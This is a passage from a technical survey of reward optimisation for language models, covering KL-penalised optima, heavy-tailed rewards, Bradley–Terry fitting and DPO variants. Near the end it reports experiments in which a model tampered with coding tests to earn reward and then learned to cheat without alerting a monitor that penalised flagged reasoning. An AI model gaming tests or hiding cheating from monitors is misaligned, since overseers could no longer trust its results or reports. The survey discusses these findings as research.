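Theorem 6 in the same paper already has a condition of this kind, but for a different procedure, which keeps only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. The theorem assumes that the probability of an error above t + 1, divided by the probability of an error above t, goes to zero as t grows, which excludes exponential tails. Theorem 5 shows that under the same procedure, a sufficiently heavy-tailed error brings the expected utility back to its starting value.

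Independence matters even when every Z is finite. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example where V is standard normal and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high rewards then come almost entirely from errors on mediocre responses. Under the KL penalty, the expected utility of the optimum tends to 1 as β falls. The footnote gives a limit of 0 for the threshold procedure, but that limit should also be 1, because among mediocre responses the better ones are far more likely to pass a high threshold. With either limit, expected utility stays bounded. Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors depend on utility, and suggest that this explains earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which optimising a learned reward eventually lowered the true one.

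### Tests on actual reward models

Whether these theorems matter for current systems depends on the tails of real reward models' reward distributions. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's rewards looked approximately normal. (The text names Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer, but the plot's caption names Starling, which is more likely because it is a reward model.) Starling's results were ambiguous. One outlier was compatible with a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to measure how slowly a tail falls, was consistent with a light one.

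The paper also reports Starling's reward scores for 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat. These rewards looked approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. This result suggests that Z is finite, and it is more relevant than the one for random tokens because Llama is a more realistic reference policy. But Z can depend on events with a probability of one in a billion, and a sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about them. A light tail in the total reward also doesn't strictly prove that the error has a light tail, though the paper argues that exceptions would be unusual.

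To look further into the tail, they searched directly for high-reward inputs using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which replaces tokens step by step to raise the reward. The best sequence it found had a reward of 2.2377 and a log-probability of −1,339.70 under Llama. A policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The paper calculates the policy's gain in reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but that product is 0.01905. The printed answer equals 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329), so most likely Llama's average reward is −0.3329 and the paper omitted a minus sign.

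The conclusion holds either way, because both gains are tiny. At the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own responses. The sequence would be worth producing only if β were below about 0.002. The search didn't cover every sequence, so better ones may exist.

Kwa and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed in the technical sense. Z is then finite for every β, and an optimal policy exists. They call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range.

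Their last experiment shows why the weaker notion is useful. They trained Pythia 1B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a reward that combined an ordinary reward model with an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Responses had at most 256 tokens, and the software adjusted β to hold the divergence near 0.5. Partway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the model produced responses made up mostly of that word, with rewards above 10⁹. An optimal policy existed throughout because the set of responses was finite, but as with the length cap, this did not guarantee that the optimal policy was sensible. They add that the result depends on their settings and that limiting the size of the rewards would have prevented it.

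### Bounded rewards

The simplest way to guarantee an optimum is to bound the reward above by some constant B, since Z is then at most exp(B/β). If the reward is also bounded below, a small divergence cannot produce a large gain. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with KL divergence D from the reference policy can change the expected value of a reward between 0 and 1 by at most √(D/2), so a divergence of 0.001 allows a gain of at most about 0.022.

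The bound has to apply to the reward of each whole response. In the token example, each token earned only 0.01, but the total had no limit. Bounding the expected reward instead of the reward does not guarantee an optimum either. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded increasing function, such as the logistic function, to the expected reward and then subtracts the KL penalty. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the policies of Theorem 3 bring this objective arbitrarily close to 1. No policy attains 1, because that would require infinite expected reward with zero divergence. The supremum is therefore finite but there is no optimum, and every near-optimal policy has almost the same utility as the untrained model.

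Bounds have a drawback when large rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues mention a trading system whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the profits to a fixed range, the size of any gain or loss beyond that range has no effect on the system's reward. The choice of bound also affects the optimum. If the reward in the token example stops growing at 5, which it reaches at 500 tokens, an optimum exists at β = 0.5 without any length cap, and its average length is about 500 tokens.

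Training can work well when the reward is naturally bounded. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 language models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on a standard test set rose from 62.8% to 76.2% for the largest model (7 billion parameters) and from 45.8% to 57.8% for the smallest (1.5 billion). The largest model's divergence from its starting point was only 0.078.

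Their method relies on the closed form, in which β log(π/π_ref) equals the reward minus β log Z, the optimal value, for every response. For each problem, it estimates β log Z from eight responses sampled from the reference policy, then adjusts the policy so that β log(π/π_ref) matches the reward minus that estimate.

Brantley and colleagues use β = 0.5 for the estimate and β = 0.001 for the adjustment. With these values, no policy can match exactly in general. In the earlier example with a 10% pass rate, every correct answer would have to become e^753 times as likely. The trained models are therefore not optimal for either objective, although both objectives have an optimum. The experiments show that training with a bounded reward can succeed, but not how much of the success is due to the bound, because they include no unbounded reward for comparison.

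## Whether a reward fitted to human comparisons exists

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum takes the reward as given. Learning the reward from human comparisons is another optimisation problem, which can lack a solution even with only two responses.

Suppose people compare responses A and B ten times, and A wins nine times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins each comparison with probability σ(d), where d is A's reward minus B's. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. Here this loss is −9 log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.9, or d = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

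If A wins all ten comparisons, the loss is −10 log σ(d). It is 0.067 at d = 5 and 0.00045 at d = 10, and it keeps falling towards zero as d grows but never reaches it, so no finite gap d gives the best fit. This can happen even when people do not always prefer A. If they prefer A 90% of the time, they will choose it in all ten comparisons with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

### Ford's condition

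According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. In 1957, Ford found the condition for a best fit, which is that however one splits the items into two nonempty groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The condition holds if one can get from any item to any other by following arrows. The best fit then exists and is unique, up to adding the same constant to every reward.

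To see why the condition is necessary, suppose some group of items never loses to the rest. Adding a positive constant to every reward in the group doesn't affect comparisons within the group or within the rest, but it makes each of the group's wins over the rest more probable. If there is at least one such win, a larger constant always gives a lower loss, so there is no best fit. If the two groups were never compared, the constant doesn't change the loss, and any best fit is one of infinitely many. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that no amount of data can then rank an item in one group against an item in the other. Some papers, such as *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), treat the fit as nonexistent in this case, although strictly it just isn't unique.

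The condition is also sufficient. Suppose it holds for n items and the highest reward exceeds the lowest by D. If we sort the items by reward, some pair of neighbours must differ by at least D/(n − 1). By the condition, some item below that gap has beaten an item above it. The model gives this win a probability of at most exp(−D/(n − 1)), so it adds at least D/(n − 1) to the loss. Rewards that are too spread out therefore have a higher loss than equal rewards, and we can ignore them. The remaining rewards, shifted to sum to zero, form a compact set, on which the loss attains its minimum.

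Suppose A beats B in nine of ten comparisons and B beats C in all ten. No best fit exists, because C has no wins. The gap between A and B stays at ln 9 while the gap between B and C goes to infinity. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this quasi-complete separation, in which some fitted probabilities are 1 but the likelihood stays below 1. A single win for C over either A or B would create a best fit, even if that win were a labelling mistake.

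More comparisons make the condition more likely to hold. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) shows that if n items are linked by pairs with at least L comparisons each, a best fit exists with probability at least 1 − n(n − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^L, where κ is the largest ratio between the exponentiated true rewards of two items. For ten items with κ = 9, so that no item is preferred to another with a true probability above 90%, this bound reaches 99% at 87 comparisons per pair. At one comparison per pair, the bound is negative and so gives no guarantee.

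### One label per pair

Preference data for language models often contain two responses to each prompt and one label. The graph for each prompt then has a single arrow, so Ford's condition fails. If the reward model could set each response's reward independently, fitting would push the reward gap in every pair to infinity.

A single label also doesn't show how close the comparison was. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. Even if the label for such a pair is random, maximum likelihood pushes the reward gap towards infinity, as it would if one response were clearly better.

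Real reward models share parameters between responses, which can ensure that a best fit exists. Suppose the reward is θ for the longer response in each pair and 0 for the shorter. If the longer one wins 60% of the time, the best θ is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, even with one label per pair. More generally, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is a form of logistic regression. No best fit exists when some choice of weights ranks at least one pair correctly and none incorrectly. Such weights always exist if the feature differences of the pairs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as pairs.

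A neural network has the same problem once it ranks every training pair correctly. In the usual design, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a linear layer on top of a language model outputs one number. Doubling that layer's weights doubles the reward gap in every pair and lowers the loss on each. Repeated doubling brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, so no finite weights minimise it.

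A best-fitting reward can exist even when the labels are certain. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) estimates the mean of a normal distribution with known variance from pairs of samples, where the label always picks the sample with the higher probability density. The known variance fixes the scale of the reward, so the labels can't push the estimate to infinity. The chosen sample is always closer to the mean, so each label shows which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on. With n labels, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n from the samples alone.

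### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues' derivation of direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on an existence assumption at every step.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a true reward r*, with people preferring y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)). Finite rewards must therefore reproduce all the preferences, which rules out cyclic preferences and any preference that holds with probability 1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that such rewards exist if the winning and losing responses come independently from a "good" and a "bad" generator. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one, which is finite if both generators can produce the response.

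The next step uses the closed form for π*, the optimal policy for r*, which assumes that Z is finite. Rearranged as before, it gives

r*(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

This also requires the reference policy to give positive probability to every response in the data. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model makes the two terms in Z cancel, so the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

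σ(β log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))).

Z has disappeared from the formula, but the assumption that it is finite has not, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

The last step replaces π* with a trainable policy π and minimises the average of −log σ(βh) over pairs, where h is log(π/π_ref) for the winner minus log(π/π_ref) for the loser. This step assumes that the loss has a minimiser, which is the assumption most likely to fail when each pair has one label.

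Rafailov and colleagues state that "under mild assumptions" every reward compatible with the Bradley–Terry model can take the form β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. Their proof subtracts β log Z from the reward, so these assumptions must include a finite partition function Z. Conversely, if π is any policy that produces only responses that π_ref can produce, the reward β log(π/π_ref) has a finite partition function, Σ π_ref(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y) = 1. DPO therefore can't produce a reward with an infinite Z, but its fit to the comparisons can still go wrong.

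### Ratios that grow without limit

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that the fit diverges in a simple case, where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The loss for a pair, log(1 + exp(−βh)), keeps falling as h grows, and changing h for one pair doesn't affect the others. Training therefore drives every h to infinity, for every β > 0.

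In the KL-penalised objective, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy if the reward is fixed. In DPO, the implied reward gap βh grows without limit, so a larger β can only slow the policy's movement. To predict the winner with probability 99%, the policy must multiply the winner's odds against the loser by 99 at β = 1, or by about 9 × 10^19 at β = 0.1, and training then continues towards 100%.

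Fisch and colleagues call the resulting policies global minimisers of the loss, but a softmax policy with finite parameters can only approach them. The loss is zero only if every losing response has a probability of exactly zero, and such a policy gives every response a positive probability.

These limits are also not unique, because any policy qualifies if it gives the losers zero probability and each winner a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference policy gives a winner and a loser equal probability. A policy that gives them 49.5% and 0.5% has the same loss as one that gives them 0.099% and 0.001%. The second policy puts the other 99.9% of its probability on responses that nobody compared.

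The limit that training approaches depends on the model. Fisch and colleagues study a model that picks each word independently, with probability proportional to the exponential of the word's score. Suppose the only words are "good", "bad" and "movie", all with an initial score of 0, and people prefer "good movie" to "bad movie". Training raises the score of "good" to some number t and lowers the score of "bad" to −t. The score of "movie" doesn't change, because that word appears in both responses.

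| t | Probability of "good movie" | Probability of "bad movie" | Probability of "good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.2% | 44% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.00003% | 99% |

The preferred response gains probability at first, then loses nearly all of it to "good good", a response that appeared in none of the comparisons. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that training never raises a certain upper bound on the preferred response's probability. A real language model takes context into account and may not behave this way, but they cite several earlier papers in which preferred responses lost probability under DPO.

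### What the remedies cost

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO maximises the probability of beating a response from some fixed policy, minus a KL penalty of strength τ. This probability acts as a reward between 0 and 1, so Z is at most exp(1/τ) and an optimum exists. The corresponding loss for a labelled pair is (h − 1/(2τ))², which is zero at a finite h. For log-linear policies, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that minimising this loss is a linear regression with an explicit solution.

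Two other remedies keep the logistic loss. One penalises large weights, and the other stops training early. The table compares the reward gap d between A and B under each method, when d is the only parameter. The weight penalty is 0.1d², and early stopping takes small gradient steps from d = 0 until the number of steps times the learning rate reaches 1. For IPO, the gap is τh.

| Method | A wins 1 of 1 | A wins 9 of 10 | A wins 10 of 10 |
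|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | No best fit | 2.20 | No best fit |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Weight penalty | 1.18 | 1.84 | 2.82 |
| Early stopping | 0.44 | 1.64 | 2.18 |

IPO ignores the amount of evidence, so a response that wins its only comparison gets a larger gap than one that wins nine out of ten. When each pair has one label, IPO aims for the same gap for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this exaggerates close comparisons and understates clear ones.

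The target may also be too small to correct the reference policy's ranking. At τ = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by e⁵. If the reference policy makes the loser e⁶ times as likely as the winner, the loser is still e times as likely after perfect training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this can happen whenever the reference policy favours the loser strongly enough.

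Like DPO, IPO controls only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this doesn't keep each response's probability close to its reference value. So although IPO removes the infinite ratios, it still allows probability to move to responses outside the data.

Fisch and colleagues point out another oddity. Suppose that y₃ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₁, and the target gap for each compared pair is 5. IPO then puts a gap of 10 between y₃ and y₁. If the data also show y₃ beating y₁, which should make the ranking more certain, that gap shrinks to 6.67.

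A weight penalty guarantees a best fit because it grows without limit as the weights do, while the loss can't fall below zero. However, the fit then depends partly on the size of the penalty. When A wins ten out of ten comparisons, cutting the penalty from 0.1d² to 0.01d² raises the fitted reward gap d from 2.82 to 4.66. The penalty also shrinks gaps that the data determine well, such as the gap for nine wins out of ten. For a language model, a penalty on the size of the weights pulls them towards zero rather than towards the reference policy.

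With early stopping, the fitted gap depends on the number of training steps. For a single label, the gap is about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9 when the number of steps times the learning rate is 10, 100 and 1,000. Training can look converged because the loss is almost flat, even though the gap is still growing. In their word-by-word model, Fisch and colleagues find that the winner's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar. A stopping time early enough for similar pairs may therefore be too early for other pairs.

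Fisch and colleagues propose distillation as a remedy. They first train an explicit reward model, then train the policy so that βh matches the difference between the two rewards for each pair. The targets are finite because any trained reward model outputs finite numbers. But the reward model is fitted to the same comparisons, so on separable data it has no best fit either. Distillation moves the problem to the reward model, where developers can use early stopping or a penalty without applying either to the policy.

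They prove that if the data cover all pairs of responses, perfect distillation gives the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective. The theorem assumes only that each response has a finite reward. This is not enough when there are infinitely many responses, as in the earlier example with a small reward for every token.

They also propose a "pessimistic" form of DPO, which adds a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction from the usual one. The penalty goes to infinity as the policy's probability of any response that the reference policy can produce goes to zero, so it rules out the limits described above. They show that, for a single pair, an approximation to this loss has a finite optimum.

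### How the remedies performed

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons and used it to relabel all the pairs, so that they knew the true reward. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The longer summary won 61% of the time in the full relabelled data, so sets that favoured short summaries were misleading.

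Each policy started from a version of PaLM 2 XS, a Google language model, that had been fine-tuned on human-written summaries. It was then trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs each, about five passes through the data. One method distilled from five reward models, each trained on a subset of the data with a different length bias. At each step, it matched the policy to whichever reward model was closest to the policy's current implied reward.

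Every method improved on the starting policy at every level of bias. When the longer summary won at most half the time, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the version with five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

On Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, which had no added bias, the differences were small. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the version with five reward models beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the five-model version won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%. Distillation from a single reward model won and lost equally often against DPO, at 48.2% each.

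These results support distillation when the data are biased, but they are weaker evidence that the missing minimiser causes DPO's problems. Fisch and colleagues chose models using validation data, so none of the policies had to approach the limit. Pessimistic DPO, which differs from DPO only by a penalty that stops the policy from approaching the limit, did no better than the distillation methods. The five-model version is also less practical, since Nath and colleagues note that it needs a carefully constructed set of reward models.

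### Statistical guarantees for DPO

Theorems about DPO usually deal with the missing minimiser by assuming that preferences are uncertain, limiting the scores, or comparing the loss with its infimum. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) do all three in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They show that the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the log-odds of the true preference, which is infinite if the preference is certain, and they later assume that no preference is certain. For their finite-sample results, they clip the scores to a fixed range so that the gaps between scores can't grow without limit.

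One of their bounds holds even without a minimiser. They measure accuracy by how often the policy raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference policy. If the expected loss is within ε of its infimum, this accuracy is within √(2ε) of the best possible. For a preference that is certain, the infimum is 0. A gap of 5 then has a loss of 0.0067, so the accuracy is within 0.12 of the best possible. They stress that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better responses, because both responses in a pair can lose probability while the odds improve.

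In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) show that a reward function's loss can be very close to the lowest in its set even if the function doesn't rank responses correctly. This can happen in sets, such as those of neural networks, where some pairs of very similar responses always get nearly equal rewards. Suppose that one response in such a pair is certain to be preferred, but no function in the set can separate their rewards by more than 0.01. The lowest loss in the set is then 0.688, while equal rewards, which don't identify the preferred response, have a loss of 0.693. This result is consistent with the bound of Wills and colleagues because they compare the loss with the infimum over all functions, which is 0 for this pair.

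Mohri and Zhong go further in their abstract, claiming that the ranking error can stay high even when the loss goes to zero. Taken literally, this is wrong for the logistic loss, because a wrongly ranked pair always has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. They recommend requiring the winner's score to exceed the loser's by a margin. With a logistic loss, a margin doesn't restore a best fit on separable data, because widening the gap between the two scores still lowers the loss. With a hinge loss, which is zero once the gap reaches the margin, a best fit exists if the model can reach the margin on every pair.

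Other results use the true preference probabilities instead of individual labels. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies policy classes too restricted to represent the true reward, and proves that the rewards implied by DPO stay within a bound that doesn't depend on β. Fisch and colleagues found the opposite. The results differ because the true probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so an infinite gap between two rewards would have an infinite loss. The bound doesn't quite prove that a minimiser exists, since the set of rewards that the policies can represent might not be closed.

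*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) instead assumes that the policy class is expressive enough to reproduce the true reward differences. A policy that reproduces them minimises the expected loss, so a minimiser exists by assumption. But the loss on a finite sample may not have one.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) lowers the observed log-odds to what they would be with two more losses on record. Ten wins out of ten then count as ten out of twelve, which gives a gap of ln 5 ≈ 1.6 instead of infinity. A single win counts as one out of three, so the corrected gap is negative. With an ensemble of such policies, the guarantee requires the data to cover only the responses of a good policy, not those of every policy. The theorem requires a large ensemble, for example 67 policies for 1,000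 prompts with 100 possible responses each and a 5% chance of failure.

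## When the optimum exists but cannot be computed or relied on

A language model with a KL penalty can lack an optimal policy only if it has infinitely many possible responses. Real models have finitely many, because their vocabularies are finite and developers limit the length of their output. If every response has a finite reward, one of them has the highest reward. Without the penalty, the policy that always gives that response is optimal. With the penalty, Z is a finite sum and there is exactly one optimal policy. Xu (2025) makes the same point in topological terms in *The Policy Cliff*, noting that a finite set is always compact and every function on it is continuous, so the usual conditions for an optimum to exist hold for any reward.

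This reply is correct, but it applies only to choosing a policy for a given reward. Fitting the reward means searching over real-valued weights, and that search can have no solution even when there are only two responses, as in the earlier example where A wins every comparison.

Knowing that a maximum exists also does not help anyone find it. With 50,000 tokens and 100 positions, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, responses. A computer that had scored 10^18 responses per second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10^36 of them. Someone who can learn about the reward only by scoring responses would have to score all of them to be certain of the maximum, because any unscored response could be the best. A reward model's weights contain more information than its scores do, but even the search by Kwa and colleagues, which used the weights, was not guaranteed to find the best string.

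Backward induction solves problems with a fixed horizon, but it runs into the same difficulty. Here the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Choosing the best first token means comparing only 50,000 numbers, but each number is a maximum over about 10^465 continuations.

### Three meanings of "no closed-form optimum"

Someone who says that a problem has no closed-form optimum may mean that no policy attains the supremum. They may also mean that an optimum exists but no formula gives it, which is the usual situation for the highest-scoring string of a neural reward model. Or they may have a formula but be unable to evaluate it, because its normaliser Z is a sum over 10^470 responses. Which of these applies depends on the penalty and on the number of responses:

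| | Without a KL penalty | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many responses | A best response exists, but usually has no formula | The optimum has a formula, but nobody can sum Z |
| Infinitely many responses | A best response may not exist | No optimum exists if Z is infinite |

Even when Z is unknown, the formula can be used to compare two responses, because Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. Generating a response token by token is harder. The optimal probability of the next token is its reference probability multiplied by Z(text with the token)/Z(text so far), where Z(text) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions of that text. Sampling from the optimum this way therefore requires a new Z for every partial response.

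Rejection sampling can sample from the optimal policy without computing Z. If no reward exceeds B, we can draw a response from the reference policy, accept it with probability exp((r − B)/β), and repeat until we accept one. The accepted responses follow the optimal policy exactly, but each one takes exp(B/β)/Z draws on average. In the earlier example with a 10% pass rate and β = 0.5, that is about 4.5 draws. If instead only one response in a million earns the reward of 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives a rewarded response 99.8% of the time, but each accepted response takes about a million draws on average.

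Estimating Z from samples fails in the same way. In this example the optimal value, β log Z, is 0.31, but 1,000 samples would almost certainly include no rewarded response and give an estimate of 0. The estimate is more reliable when success is common. Accuracy levelled off at about eight samples per problem when Brantley and colleagues varied the number for a model with 3 billion parameters. But with a 10% pass rate, all eight samples are wrong 43% of the time, which gives an estimated value of 0 instead of 0.247.

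### What training does instead

Developers usually improve a policy gradually instead of calculating the optimum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which uses PPO. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the KL penalty. PPO then adjusts the weights so that responses that scored better than expected become more likely. It clips the objective, which removes any further benefit from changing a probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in a single update.

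The identity for the penalised objective shows that any policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(π‖π*). This gap usually cannot be calculated, because it depends on π*. PPO also learns only from responses the policy generates. If one response in a million earns a reward, the policy would have to generate about a million responses before PPO had one success to learn from.

*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that policy gradient algorithms converge to the optimal value when rewards are nonnegative. The algorithms search only policies that give every action a positive probability. The paper shows that the supremum of the value over these policies equals the maximum over all policies, although a policy that attains the maximum may lie outside the set searched. The result doesn't cover objectives with a KL penalty, so it doesn't establish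 how close PPO comes to the penalised optimum.

Brantley and colleagues prove a bound for a general version of their method. They assume that the policy class contains π*, that β log(π/π_ref) is bounded, and that the reference policy answers every problem correctly with at least some fixed positive probability. Under these assumptions, the expected reward, averaged over training rounds, approaches that of π* as the number of rounds and the number of samples per problem, N, grow. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. They say that guarantees for policy-gradient methods such as PPO often need a stronger assumption called policy completeness, which roughly means that the class contains an improved version of each of its policies.

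Their experiments suggest that PPO did not reach the optimum. With the largest model, PPO achieved 74.4% accuracy with a divergence of 0.133, compared with 76.2% and 0.078 for their own method. On these figures, PPO's model has a lower penalised objective for every β, so it can't be optimal for any of them. The difference in accuracy is only nine problems out of 500 and could be due to chance, but even if the accuracies were equal, PPO's larger divergence would still give its model a lower objective.

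Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. When ties are negligible, its divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table compares it with the KL-penalised optimum at the same divergence, for a reward that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy:

| n | Divergence | Expected reward, best-of-n | Expected reward, penalised optimum |
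|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 |

When rewards are pass/fail and best-of-n breaks ties at random, best-of-n exactly matches the penalised optimum for some β, because both methods change only the overall probability of passing. But this β varies between prompts. With n = 8, it is 0.40 for a prompt with a 10% pass rate and 0.18 for one with a 50% pass rate.

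### When a small change in the reward switches the optimum

Even if a developer could find the optimal policy for a reward, a slightly different reward might have a completely different one. Xu studies this in discounted MDPs. If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal action value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ), so optimal values are stable. But the optimal actions may change even when δ is small.

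The optimal policy is continuous at a reward function R₀ if each state has exactly one optimal action under R₀ and under every reward function close enough to it (Xu, Theorem 2.7). This means that as rewards approach R₀, the optimal action in each state approaches the optimal action for R₀. With finitely many actions, a small enough change in reward doesn't alter the optimal policy at all. If the best action's value exceeds every other action's by at least g in every state, any reward change of less than g(1 − γ)/2 is small enough.

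When actions tie, a small change in the reward function can make the policy change abruptly. Suppose several actions are optimal in some state and a rule picks one of them. Xu raises the value of an unchosen optimal action by ε and uses the Bellman equation to find a reward function that produces the new values. This function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, but the rule must now pick that action, however small ε is. Randomising equally among m tied actions doesn't prevent an abrupt change, because breaking the tie moves (m − 1)/m of the probability to the action with the raised value.

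For example, suppose that there is one decision, action A has a reward of 1, and the reference policy takes A and B equally often. The table shows the optimal probability of B:

| Reward of B | No penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.4975 |
| 1 | Any probability | 0.50 | 0.5000 |
| 1.001 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.5025 |

The penalty makes the optimum unique and turns the jump into a smooth change, although the change is still steep when β is small. Xu proves a general bound for an entropy bonus of strength α. If rewards change by at most δ, the probability of any set of actions in a given state changes by at most δ/(2α(1 − γ)). In this one-step example γ = 0, and because the reference policy is uniform, the KL penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.005, twice the actual change. The drawback is that the policy sometimes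 takes worse actions. With rewards of 1 and 0.9 and α = 0.1, it takes the worse action 27% of the time.

Switching between tied actions does not lower the original reward, but it matters when the actions differ in a way the reward does not measure. Suppose A and B are both correct answers, but B comes with an invented justification. A reward for correctness alone makes them tie, and a tiny bonus for B's style makes B optimal. Pass/fail rewards produce many such ties. Learned rewards rarely tie exactly, but when two rewards are nearly equal, a small error can reverse their order.

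Xu's evidence comes mainly from other researchers' experiments. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with coding tests when the reward depended only on passing them, and the rate of attempts reached nearly 80%. In a related experiment, researchers penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, and the model learned to cheat without alerting the monitor. Xu interprets this as a jump between policies but acknowledges that the size of the change in reward is unknown. Undetected cheating still earned a high reward, so an incomplete reward is enough to explain the result without a discontinuity.

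In another example, a model loses 0.0003 of reward for each token by which it misses a length target. If it misses by 1,000 tokens, it loses 0.3, or 30% of the reward for a correct answer. This is not a small change either, although Xu calls the penalty a tie-breaker.

Xu also ran a more direct test on a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Slightly changing the safety reward model shifted scores on a range of safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. These comparisons use one trained model per setting, and Xu notes that random noise in training also makes runs differ. Separating the effects of these changes from noise would require repeated runs with the same reward.

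### When the optimum is a bad policy

The optimum of a learned reward can also be stable and easy to calculate but still be a bad policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the third response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula for the penalised optimum then gives:

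| β | Expected reward | Expected quality | Probability of the worst response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
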